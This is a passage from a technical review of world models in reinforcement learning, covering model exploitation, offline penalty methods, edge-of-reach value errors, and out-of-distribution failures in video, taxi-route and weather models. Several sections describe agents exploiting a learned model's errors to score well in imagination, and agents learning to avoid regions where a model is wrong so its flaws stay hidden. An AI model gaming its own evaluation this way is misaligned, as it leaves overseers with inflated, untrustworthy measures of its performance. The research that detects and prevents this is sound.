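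One example is BorderWorld, a grid surrounded by cells that the agent can never enter. Moving west lowers the agent's x-coordinate by one almost everywhere, so a network tends to predict the same at the edge, which puts the agent inside the border. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and is ten steps away, and γ is 0.9. Heading for the goal is then worth 0.9⁹, or 0.39. If the value function initially assigns 1 to unseen states, walking into the border appears to be worth 0.9, so the agent does that instead. Because the agent never reaches the border cell, real experience can't correct that cell's value.

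Aminmansour and colleagues avoided the problem by running a model backwards from real states, so that the agent only updates the values of imagined states towards those of real ones. In BorderWorld, their method worked with an imperfect model where earlier methods failed, and they found the same pattern in three standard test environments.

Training can also hide a model's errors. According to Reka, an agent trained inside a model may learn to avoid the regions where the model is wrong, so its real returns stay high while the model remains unreliable for other agents. WorldModelGym therefore uses a policy that was trained beforehand and frozen. The policy acts in the real environment but sees only the model's predicted images, and the model's score is the share of its normal return that the policy still earns.

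### Short rollouts from real states

If error grows with the number of steps, one defence is to take fewer of them. Janner and colleagues built a method on this, called MBPO, which repeats four steps:

1. Act in the real environment with the current policy and store the results.
2. Train an ensemble of seven networks to predict the next state and reward.
3. Pick stored states at random and run the model from each for k steps, using the current policy.
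4. Improve the policy on these short rollouts.

Each rollout starts from a state that really occurred, so after k steps its distribution of states can be off by at most kε, however long the task is. The experiments used 1,000-step tasks in which simulated robots run or hop, with k between 1 and 25.

Their theory supported the method less than one might expect. Taken literally, the first bound they derived was best at k = 0, which means not using the model at all. The bound favoured a k above zero only when they put in the measured rate at which the model's error grew with the change in policy.

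With this method, a simulated four-legged robot learned as much in 300,000 real steps as it did in 3 million with a leading method that used no model. On the hopping task, increasing the rollout length k from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, though single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse, and at 500 steps the model was too inaccurate for effective learning. The researchers also checked whether the agent exploited the model's errors and found little sign of it. Predicted and real returns agreed closely on the hopping task, and across all tasks the model tended to underestimate the real return. Exploitation is therefore a risk of long, unchecked optimization against a model, and an agent that keeps rollouts short and continues to collect real data may largely avoid it.

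A fixed rollout length k is crude because a model may be reliable for 20 steps from some states and for none from others. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) modifies MBPO to estimate where the model is reliable and adapt the rollouts accordingly.

### Penalties and halts

MBPO's first step collects real experience that can correct the model. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent has only a fixed set of recordings, so it never gets that correction. Two methods from 2020 address this by making the agent pessimistic about situations that the data cover poorly.

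Yu and colleagues' method, MOPO, subtracts a penalty from every predicted reward:

r̃(z, a) = r(z, a) − λ u(z, a)

where u estimates the model's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The identity for J_model − J_real explains why this works. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough to cover the loss of value that such an error can cause, the penalized return in the model can't exceed the real return. A policy that does well under the penalty must then do at least as well in reality.

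In theory, for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ is γ / (1 − γ) = 99, so an uncertainty of 0.01 subtracts 0.99 from the reward, nearly the maximum for one step. Yu and colleagues instead tuned λ. For u they used the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicted, and they acknowledge that this estimate comes with no guarantee. The estimate also includes aleatoric uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, gives the same formula but describes u as disagreement within the ensemble, which is closer to epistemic uncertainty.

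MOPO beat unpenalized MBPO on 11 of 12 sets of recordings from simulated robots. The exception was a one-legged hopper with recordings partly from an expert. On a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100, MOPO scored 23.7 on this set, MBPO 56.0 and plain imitation of the recordings 111.9. When the data are narrow but good, copying them can work much better than planning with a model of them. MOPO also beat MBPO on a task that required new behavior. From recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run, MOPO learned to make it jump while running and earned a return of 4,017, compared with 2,971 for MBPO. The best recorded episode would have earned 1,809 on the same task.

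*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) divides state-action pairs into known ones, where the model's error is guaranteed to be at most some α, and unknown ones. An unknown action sends the agent to an extra state called HALT, which it can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. MOPO lets a policy cross an uncertain region at a penalty, whereas MOReL effectively ends the rollout there. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends rollouts in regions without data, and shows that this amounts to planning in a model like MOReL's but without the negative reward.

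MOReL's guarantee makes the price of caution explicit. With plenty of data and a good planner, the loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

(2 R_max / (1 − γ)) × E[γᵀ]

where T is the step at which the best policy first does something unknown. Rewards here run from −R_max to R_max, so the first factor is the whole range of possible returns. With γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 90% of that range if the best policy leaves the known region after 10 steps, but only 5% if it leaves after 300. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no method that learns from the same recordings can do much better. Pessimism protects the agent from imaginary successes, but it can't tell the agent whether an untried action would have worked.

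### The edge of what rollouts reach

Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, questioned whether these defences work for the reason their inventors gave. If model error is the problem, a perfect model should solve it. They replaced the learned model in the standard procedure with the true dynamics. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so every uncertainty penalty became zero.

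Performance fell sharply on most of the tasks when the true dynamics replaced the learned model. The score of MOBILE, a leading penalty method, dropped by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets, although it hardly changed on two of the three cheetah datasets. On recordings of a two-legged walker that included expert data, it dropped from 115.2 to 7.7.

They attribute this to short rollouts, which leave some states' values uncorrected. Suppose rollouts last five steps and some state is exactly five steps from the nearest recorded one, so it can appear only at the end of a rollout. The training rule uses that state's value as a target for the state before it, but never updates the value itself, because the rollout stops before the agent tries any action there. The value can be far too high, and the error then spreads backwards to other states. The policy steers towards these edge-of-reach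 states because they seem valuable. The same fault in the value updates occurs in BorderWorld, where the model invented the state, but here it occurs even though the state is real and every prediction is correct.

Two further results support this account. In a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, the standard procedure failed, and correcting the values at 0.4% of states fixed it. On the walker, the estimated values grew so large that rewards of around 100 million would have been needed to justify them. The predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones, so inflated reward predictions cannot explain those values. Sims and colleagues argue that uncertainty penalties had helped because model uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where the edge-of-reach states also are.

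The paper's own method, RAVL, drops the dynamics penalty. It trains several value functions and uses the lowest of their estimates, so the result is conservative wherever they disagree. On the walker, RAVL scored 115.5 with the learned model and 103.5 with the true one.

The objection is convincing for these benchmarks, where Sims and colleagues note that the learned models are already very accurate. It doesn't explain the fireballs, because Ha and Schmidhuber's controller had no value function. That controller evolved on predicted survival over whole games, so its high scores came from the model's own errors. When an agent fails after training in imagination, it is useful to compare predicted rewards with real ones for the same actions. If the rewards agree but the values are enormous, a better world model won't help. Sims and colleagues regard the two problems as separate and suggest combining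 RAVL with an uncertainty penalty where the model is poor.

### Tests on images and robots

Most of this evidence comes from simulations in which the model receives the exact positions and speeds of the simulated bodies. Several newer studies apply the same defences to robots and to models that work from images. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots, combining it with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

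*Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter to DreamerV3, the predecessor of Dreamer 4. An ensemble of small networks predicts each next observation in coded form, and the filter flags a step if the networks disagree unusually strongly for that point in a rollout. The agent discards any rollout with too many flagged steps. In a highway simulator, the agent's reward rose from 375 to 476 and its distance from 391 to 502 metres, but crash intensity also rose, from 2,449 to 3,064. If that measure adds up over a drive, the intensity per metre hardly changed, so the agent got further without driving more safely. The agent also received a bonus for exploring uncertain states, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the filter. Such a filter may also miss the kind of rollout that Berger and colleagues found, which returns to familiar states but is still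 wrong.

Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, put the penalty into a planner that searches for actions leading to a goal image. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on the latents of the training images. Latents unlike those in training come back distorted, so the planner adds the distortion to a plan's cost:

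cost = distance to goal + w × Σ reconstruction error

This planner has no learned value function and therefore no edge-of-reach problem, so it is a cleaner test of whether avoiding unfamiliar predictions helps. In simulation, the final distance from the goal fell from 9.23 to 5.37 for folding cloth and from 1.39 to 1.01 for moving a rope, but only from 0.39 to 0.36 for pushing small particles. Each figure is an average over five scenes and the best of four penalty weights, and choosing the best weight probably exaggerates the gains. For cloth, raising the penalty weight w from 0.25 to 0.375 removed most of the improvement.

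Their autoencoder also checks each predicted state without considering the action that led to it. A gripper holding a piece of fruit appears often in the training data, so if a plan closes the gripper three centimetres too far to the left and the model wrongly predicts a successful grasp, the plan would incur little or no penalty.

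## Do larger models infer what their data never showed?

Penalties and early stops keep a planner away from predictions its model has little data for. They would matter less if the model had learned the general rules of its environment, because those rules would also apply to situations missing from the training data. Many researchers hope that networks will learn such rules once they have enough data and enough parameters (the adjustable weights whose number is the usual measure of a model's size).

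Testing this requires knowing what the training data left out. When a model trained on a large collection of internet video predicts correctly, it is hard to tell whether it learned a rule or the data contained a similar clip. Researchers have therefore designed experiments in which the training data has a known gap, such as ball speeds outside a fixed range, turns that a sensible taxi driver would avoid, or storms above a certain strength.

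### Balls outside the training range

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, used a simple physics simulator to make videos of coloured balls. Each video showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball moving sideways while falling under gravity. The researchers trained video models with 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million of these videos. Each model received three frames, which is enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. The researchers then compared the speeds in the generated videos with the simulator's.

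For a ball rolling at a speed within the training range, the average error fell from 0.022 with the smallest model and dataset to 0.012 with the largest, close to the measurement error of 0.010. For balls whose speed or size lay outside the training range, the largest model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large, even though the only rule to learn was that the ball keeps its speed. More data didn't reliably help. A model with 90 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the dataset grew from 30,000 videos to 3 million. A model with 456 million parameters did no better than the smaller ones.

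Scale did help with new combinations of familiar things. The test scenes showed a red ball and four other objects falling and colliding. The four came from eight types, such as jars and bars, which gives 70 possible combinations, and 10 of these were kept for testing. People judged whether the generated videos broke the laws of physics.

| Parameters | Combinations in training | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
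|---|---|---|---|
| 456 million | 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 456 million | 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 456 million | 60 | 2% | 10% |
| 90 million | 60 | 3% | 24% |

Each combination came with 100,000 videos, so variety and quantity grew together. The added variety probably made the difference, because models trained on 600,000 videos already produced plausible videos 97% of the time for the six familiar combinations. Even those six included every pair of object types, so the models only had to recombine interactions that were in their data. Such recombination can't produce the motion of a ball that is faster than any in training.

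### Laws or stored examples

Kang, Yue and colleagues also examined the models' errors. They trained one model on slow balls (speeds from 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4). When the first three frames showed a ball of medium speed, the generated ball sped up or slowed down until it resembled one of the two groups. When the gap between the two speed ranges was narrower, the model got most of the missing speeds right. Adding some of the missing speeds to the training data also helped, even though the number of videos stayed the same.

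In another test, the training videos showed only fast balls rolling to the right. The model then made slow balls roll too fast. When the researchers added mirror images, so that fast balls also rolled to the left, some slow balls reversed direction after the third frame. The researchers suggest that the model had matched the slow ball to a mirrored video as the closest example. (In velocity alone, a fast ball rolling the same way would be closer, so "closest" depends on how the network compares videos.)

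The researchers also tested which features the models use to match a new case to their training examples. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model given three frames of a blue ball turned it into a blue square, and it turned a red square into a ball. This happened in all 1,400 test cases. In similar comparisons, the models prioritized colour, then size, velocity and shape. The researchers call this "case-based" generalization, meaning that the model imitates the most similar training example and has not learned a general law.

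Copying the nearest example can't be the whole explanation. For collisions, the researchers removed some combinations of the two balls' speeds from the training data. Errors stayed small when the missing combinations were surrounded by ones in the data, and became large only outside the data's range. A model that blends nearby examples would behave this way, and within that range its predictions could be indistinguishable from those of a model that had learned the law. High accuracy on ordinary test videos therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned the law or is blending examples.

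The models in these experiments were small by current standards and, apart from their tokenizer, had no training on other videos. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) is more optimistic about large commercial models, citing Google's Veo 3, which can generate a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity, momentum and deformation. But people have filmed many bouncing balls, so this example fits either explanation. *PhyWorldBench* (2025) tested twelve leading video generators and found that they still struggled with realistic motion and physical plausibility. *World Models*, a 2026 survey with the same title as Ha and Schmidhuber's paper, concludes that such models capture patterns that correlate with physics, such as objects falling, but do not enforce physical laws.

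Broad pretraining may still help. What Hafner and colleagues' Minecraft model learned about actions did generalize to other regions, but only to ones that appeared in its training videos. A test like the one with the balls is hard to run on Veo 3 because nobody has a list of what its training data lack.

### A street map with impossible streets

City streets are a stricter test than ball speeds, because a turn at an intersection is either possible or not. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on taxi routes in Manhattan. Each route had a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "north-east", and the model learned to predict the next direction. The intersection is the state, the turn is the action, and the street map gives the dynamics,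 but the model never receives the map.

The starting points and destinations came from real taxi rides, and the researchers computed the routes in three ways. One dataset had 2.9 million shortest routes. Another had 31 million routes that were shortest after the researchers altered the street lengths to imitate traffic. The last had 91 million random walks through the city. The researchers trained one model with 89 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion on each dataset, then analysed the one that predicted held-out routes better. This was the smaller model for the shortest routes and the larger model for the other two datasets.

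The models did very well by the usual measures. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time between places it had not seen paired before.

Making legal turns is a weak test of a world model, as Vafa and colleagues show with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns, and a move is legal until its column is full. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, even though it contains no information about the board.

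The researchers therefore reconstructed the map that the models' routes implied. They sampled 6,400 pairs of starting points and destinations and had each model generate a route for each pair. An algorithm then traced the routes on a map that at first had only Manhattan's real intersections. For each turn, it drew the matching real street if there was one. Otherwise it added a made-up street to make the route possible, within limits on street length and the number of streets at each intersection.

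Even the map from the random-walk model had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. To test whether random errors could explain this, the researchers changed turns at random in correct routes, as often as the model made errors. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random.

The errors mattered when the taxi had to leave its planned route. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a different legal one, chosen at random, and checked whether the model still produced a valid route to the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes by the probability of a detour at each turn.

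| Training routes | No detours | 1% | 10% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The dataset's size implies that the shortest routes average about 38 turns. With a 1% chance of a forced detour at each turn, about 68% of them (0.99³⁸) would have no detour, and the model completed 69%. It apparently failed on most routes that had even one. The cause is probably the same lack of variety as in the robot data, where operators took only one action in each situation. A taxi on the shortest route never turns away from its destination, so the training data contain no examples of recovering from such a turn.

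A bigger model and more data of the same kind didn't fix this. The model trained on altered street lengths had about 17 times as many parameters and about 11 times as many training routes as the one trained on plain shortest routes, but it handled detours no better. With 10% detours, the model trained on random walks succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 3% for the model trained on altered street lengths. The random-walk dataset also had three times as many routes, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of variety, but the extra quantity alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

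Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. A model trained on synthetic games made almost no illegal moves after forced detours, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

### A good map and a wrong position

The model trained on random walks handled most detours but still implied impossible streets, even though it had learned an accurate street map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the reason in the same model's internal activity. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could read the taxi's current position from that activity with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activity to represent a neighbouring intersection, the model usually chose the correct turn for the new position. In 89% of their tests, they could also read off which intersection a given turn would lead to.

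The model made errors because it sometimes misidentified its position on this map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its internal space, so their codes overlap. When the code for the current intersection is weak, the code for another can become stronger, and the model then chooses a turn that is legal there but not at its actual position. This happened mainly on long routes with the destination still far away. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. Artificially strengthening the correct code raised the share of test routes without an illegal turn from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on the paper's version of the detour test from 63.1% to 71.9%.

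Vafa and colleagues correctly found that the model's routes implied an impossible map, but the map inside the model was not necessarily impossible. A model with a bad map needs better data about the streets, while this one might need only more training on long routes, as Beckmann and colleagues suggest, or a more reliable way to track its position.

The new analysis supports the conclusion about variety. In the models trained on shortest routes, with or without altered street lengths, the researchers could reliably read the position for only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections. The analysis also makes it less clear that size itself is what helps. A narrower network with the same number of layers, trained on the same random walks, passed 77.5% of detour tests, compared with 63.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which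 used a network of that narrower shape with 88 million parameters, found that adding layers substantially improved results on the taxi task, while widening them made almost no difference. Extra layers give the network more steps to update its position, whereas extra width mostly gives it more room to store information.

### Storms stronger than any in training

A weather model is a world model without actions. It predicts the state of the atmosphere a few hours ahead, and its longer forecasts are rollouts. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) used the weather model FourCastNet to test whether a model can learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They use "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but absent from the training data.

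The researchers started with global weather data from 1979 to 2015 and removed every sample in which sea-level air pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this cut removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. It also shrank the dataset by a quarter. For comparison, they trained one version of the model on all the data and another on a dataset that was also a quarter smaller but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

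Hurricane Lee in 2023 was one of them, and its winds increased by 140 km/h in a single day. Almost all of the 255 forecasts from the version trained on the full data predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, which counts as Category 5 in this dataset. The version trained without strong storms predicted that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days, in effect a moderate Category 3 storm.

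The other storms gave similar results. When the forecast began while a storm was still weak, this version predicted some strengthening on the first day, but the strengthening slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of its training data. When the forecast began after the storm had passed that limit, it predicted weakening. Berger and colleagues saw much the same thing with simulated robots, where rollouts drifted from unfamiliar states back to common ones. Nothing in the forecasts indicated a problem, and this version was as accurate as the others on global weather and weaker storms.

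The model could, however, generalize from strong storms in other oceans. Sun and colleagues trained two more versions, one without strong storms in the western Pacific and one without them in the North Atlantic. Each predicted that strong storms would intensify in the ocean where its training data had none, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the version trained without strong storms there did about as well as the one trained on the full data. The researchers found this surprising because the inputs implicitly contain the location, so a model could have learned that strong storms occur only in certain places.

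Storms outside the tropics didn't help the model, although their pressures often fall just as low and the reduced dataset still contained many of them. These storms draw their energy mainly from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw it from heat released by condensing water vapour, so pressure and wind are related differently in the two kinds of storm. It seems the model could apply what it had learned about a familiar kind of storm to a new ocean, much as the video models could combine familiar objects in new ways, but could not predict how that kind of storm behaves at an unfamiliar strength.

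Sun and colleagues directly checked whether the model obeyed one physical law, the balance between pressure and wind around a cyclone's centre. The version trained on the full data violated it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and no less than the version trained without strong storms, yet it forecast Category 5 storms far better. The missing examples are therefore a more likely cause of the model's failure than this particular violation of physics.

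The experiment used only one model, so it cannot show whether a larger one would do better. Sun and colleagues expect other weather models to have the same problem because they learn in a similar way, but testing this by retraining a newer model without the strongest storms in its data would be expensive. Most later studies have instead tested already trained models on weather more extreme than the historical record.

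### Record weather and average forecasts

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record-breaking weather. For each place and calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind from 1979 to 2017, then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records, including 162,751 heat records. They compared the AI forecasts with those of HRES, a leading model that computes the weather from physical equations. The AI models were mostly better across all weather, but HRES was better on the records at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft upper limit.

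Part of this error has a different cause from the failure in the cyclone experiment, though the two look alike. A model trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's temperature follows a normal distribution with a mean of 38°C and a standard deviation of 2°C, and the record is 40°C. A perfect model of this kind predicts 38°C. The temperature has a 16% chance of beating the record, and when it does, it averages 41.05°C, so the forecast is about 3°C too low. On days that beat the record by at least 2°C, the average is 42.7°C and the forecast is 4.7°C too low. The error grows with the margin even though the model has learned the distribution exactly.

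HRES, by contrast, simulates one possible course of the weather, which can reach extremes that an average smooths out. Zhang and colleagues anticipated part of the problem and repeated the comparison on cases where the forecast itself exceeded the record. HRES still did better, but this test also compared an average with a single possible future.

A fairer comparison uses models that produce many possible futures, known as an ensemble, and checks the probabilities they give to a record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared two AI ensembles with the leading physics-based one for 2022. At three days ahead, the AI ensembles' error in the probability of record heat was 21% and 24% lower. Between 39% and 45% of the heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble,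 compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model. (A standard statistical correction brought the physics-based figure down to between 9% and 16%, so much of the difference came from an ensemble with too narrow a spread. The AI models still had better overall scores for extremes after the correction.)

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI ensembles with the same physics-based one on events further beyond the old records. It measured the margin by which each record was broken in standard deviations of the local yearly extremes. In two-day heat forecasts, the AI ensembles scored 18% to 34% better than the physics-based one at the old record, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations beyond it.

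Those percentages can mislead because the score covers all days, including those when no record fell. The physics-based ensemble predicted the most extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models gained mainly by raising fewer false alarms. Such heat occurred in only 28 cases (counting each place and time separately), and in those, three of the four AI models did worse than the physics-based ensemble by the same measure. The result for extreme cold is stronger evidence that AI models can predict beyond local records. All four beat the physics-based ensemble on the 203 cases that occurred, and WeatherNext 2 had about half the ensemble's error. For wind, the results varied by model and got worse for longer forecasts.

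Other choices can change the ranking too. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison, the best model for record temperatures depended on which of two reconstructions of past weather they treated as the truth. HRES still predicted the strength of record winds best with either reconstruction. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated each model's single forecasts in the same way before comparing them, and found that GraphCast and FuXi were usually the most informative about extremes, even at record levels. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that the models contained similar amounts of information and that their ranking depended mostly on how heavily a score penalized false alarms compared with misses.

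These results weaken the claim that AI weather models cannot predict beyond the historical record. They don't contradict the cyclone experiment, because weather that breaks a local record may not be new to a model trained on the whole world. A temperature that is unprecedented in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the atmosphere may behave similarly in both. Zhang and colleagues mention a likely example: GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, perhaps because similar storms had occurred elsewhere.

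### Hurricane tracks and hurricane strength

AI models have also become some of the best hurricane forecasters. Michael Lowry reports in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) that Google DeepMind's model was the most accurate of the 2026 season up to early September. Its forecasts of storms' paths beat the official ones from the US National Hurricane Center in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that the model also ranked first in the 2025 Atlantic season, with the official forecast second. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a paper in *Nature* showing that the model's three-day cyclone forecasts were, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones.

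A model that predicts a storm's track well may still fail to predict intensities absent from its training data, because the track depends largely on the large-scale winds around the storm, which are not rare. The clearest example is the FourCastNet version trained without strong storms. It predicted the tracks of Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on the full data, but badly underestimated their strength.

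A model can also predict storm tracks well on average but do poorly on unusual ones. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, assessed newer models' forecasts of storm position and strength separately. FGN, the Google DeepMind design behind WeatherNext 2, forecast position better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare from 2025. But it underestimated the storms' peak winds for much of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference values. The weak winds may come from FGN's training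 data rather than a failure to extrapolate. FGN learned mostly from a reconstruction of past weather that underestimates cyclone winds, and its predicted winds stayed close to that reconstruction even after fine-tuning on better data.

Google DeepMind reports state-of-the-art accuracy for storm intensity as well as track. But an ordinary season doesn't test whether the model can predict intensities absent from its training data, because the world averages five to seven Category 5 storms a year and several decades of records contain many examples. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the model without those storms, as Sun and colleagues did with FourCastNet.

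## Which kinds of varied data reduce hallucination?

The storm and taxi experiments traced failures to gaps in the training data. If such gaps are the main cause of hallucination, filling them with more varied data should reduce it, and Hansen and Wang built their study around that claim. They argue that coverage matters more than architecture or model size, and they attribute each of three kinds of hallucination to a different gap. In their account, a tokenizer draws the wrong walls because it was trained on too few mazes, a dynamics model ignores the action because its data rarely show different actions from the same state, and a rollout diverges when it enters states that are rare in the recordings.

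### A dataset that comes with its simulators

To test this, researchers need full control over the training data and a way to collect more. Hansen and Wang therefore assembled MMBench2, a dataset of 65,600 recordings (427 hours of video) from 210 simulated tasks, including tabletop manipulation, walking, mazes and arcade games. Every recording includes the actions and rewards, and every task has a live simulator in which researchers can check a prediction against the true outcome or record new behaviour. Hansen and Wang used 200 tasks for training and held out the other 10.

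The MMBench2 team considered the 4,000 expert demonstrations in the earlier MMBench too uniform for a world model. For MMBench2, they often altered the expert's actions by shrinking them, reversing them, repeating the previous one or adding noise. They also recorded episodes with random actions, with no actions and with people playing by keyboard. Sometimes they added noise until the agent reached an unusual state, then let the expert take over again in the same episode. This produced examples of recovery, which the shortest taxi routes in Manhattan lacked.

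The model trained on this data follows the design of Dreamer 4 and has 350 million parameters, about 100 million in the tokenizer and the rest in the dynamics model.

### The same recordings in different proportions

Hansen and Wang's first remedy needs no new recordings. Picking training frames at random favors tasks with long episodes, so they trained the model further with every task equally likely to supply the next example. The 20 smallest tasks, which hold 0.7% of the frames, then supply about 10% of the examples, while the share of the 20 largest falls from 26% to about 10%.

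To measure the effect, they compared each rollout with a very simple forecast that repeats the last real frame. Both get a score for pixel accuracy in decibels (dB), and the difference is the rollout gain:

gain = 10 log₁₀(squared error of the repeated frame / squared error of the rollout)

A gain of zero means the model predicts no better than a frozen picture, and 3 dB means it has half the frozen picture's squared error. The comparison is useful because many scenes barely change, so a model can get high pixel accuracy by predicting no motion.

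The table shows the average changes on new recordings of the 200 training tasks. The shuffle ratio is the model's error with shuffled actions divided by its error with the correct ones, so a higher ratio means the predictions depend more on the action.

| Part trained on balanced tasks | Reconstruction (dB) | Shuffle ratio | Rollout gain (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer only | +0.46 | +0.02 | +0.42 |
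| Dynamics model only | −0.01 | +0.27 | +0.68 |
| Both | +0.44 | +0.29 | +0.88 |

With both parts rebalanced, all three measures, one for each kind of hallucination, improved. The 0.88 dB gain corresponds to about 18% less squared error. Some of the improvement could come from the additional training, because the table compares each version with the original model. However, all three versions had the same amount of additional training, so the differences between them must come from the sampling or chance. Rebalancing the dynamics model's data as well as the tokenizer's added 0.46 dB and accounts for nearly all of the increase in the shuffle ratio.

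Rebalancing changes the proportions of a dataset but can't add mazes that were never recorded, and it made almost no difference on the 10 held-out tasks. The rollout gain was −12.44 dB before and −12.52 dB after, which means the model's squared error was about 18 times that of predicting a frozen picture.

### Fifty new recordings per task

Hansen and Wang then collected new data for the 10 unseen tasks and for 10 familiar ones. They recorded 50 episodes per task from each of five sources and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each source. Four of the sources were no action, random actions, an expert policy and human play.

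The fifth was curiosity, which means collecting data where the model is likely to be wrong. The model predicts the results of several candidate action sequences, and a signal computed from each prediction estimates how likely it is to be a hallucination. The agent carries out the sequence with the highest estimate, and the real outcome becomes training data.

They tested each copy by using it to plan in the simulators. The planner looked 32 steps ahead and made a new plan every 16 steps. Scores run from 0 to 1, and random actions score 0.118. These are the results for the unseen tasks:

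| New training data | Rollout gain (dB) | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No action | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All combined | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Curiosity-driven data collection reached 90% of the score achieved with expert data, without an expert or a human player. This makes it promising for new environments, where there may be no expert yet.

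Other rows are harder to explain. Fine-tuning on recordings with no action improved the rollouts by 13 dB but made planning much worse. The model without new data scored more than twice as much as random actions despite its terrible rollouts. One likely reason is that the task scores also depend on an imitation policy, which learns alongside the world model and suggests the actions from which the planner starts its search. If that policy also learned from the new recordings, the ones with no action may have taught it to do nothing, while expert data would have improved its suggestions.

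The combined data had the best score, but it also contained several times as many recordings as any single source. The scores are averages over only three episodes per task, so the difference between 0.362 and 0.390 may be due to chance. On the 10 familiar tasks, the combined data scored 0.308, below expert data at 0.355 and human play at 0.384. The source hardly affected prediction on these tasks, with rollout gains between 5.05 and 5.30 dB for every source, including no action. Presumably the original training data already covered these tasks well enough.

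### The best source depends on the test

Hansen and Wang measured the rollout gains for the unseen tasks on a test set with equal amounts of expert and human data, and they also report each half separately. On expert recordings, the model fine-tuned on expert data gained 2.64 dB, compared with 2.20 dB for human play. On human recordings, the gain was 5.58 dB for human play, 3.59 dB for random actions and only 3.04 dB for expert data. An expert usually heads for the goal, while people playing freely also try things unrelated to it. Data from near the goal helps planning scores more, because good plans go there.

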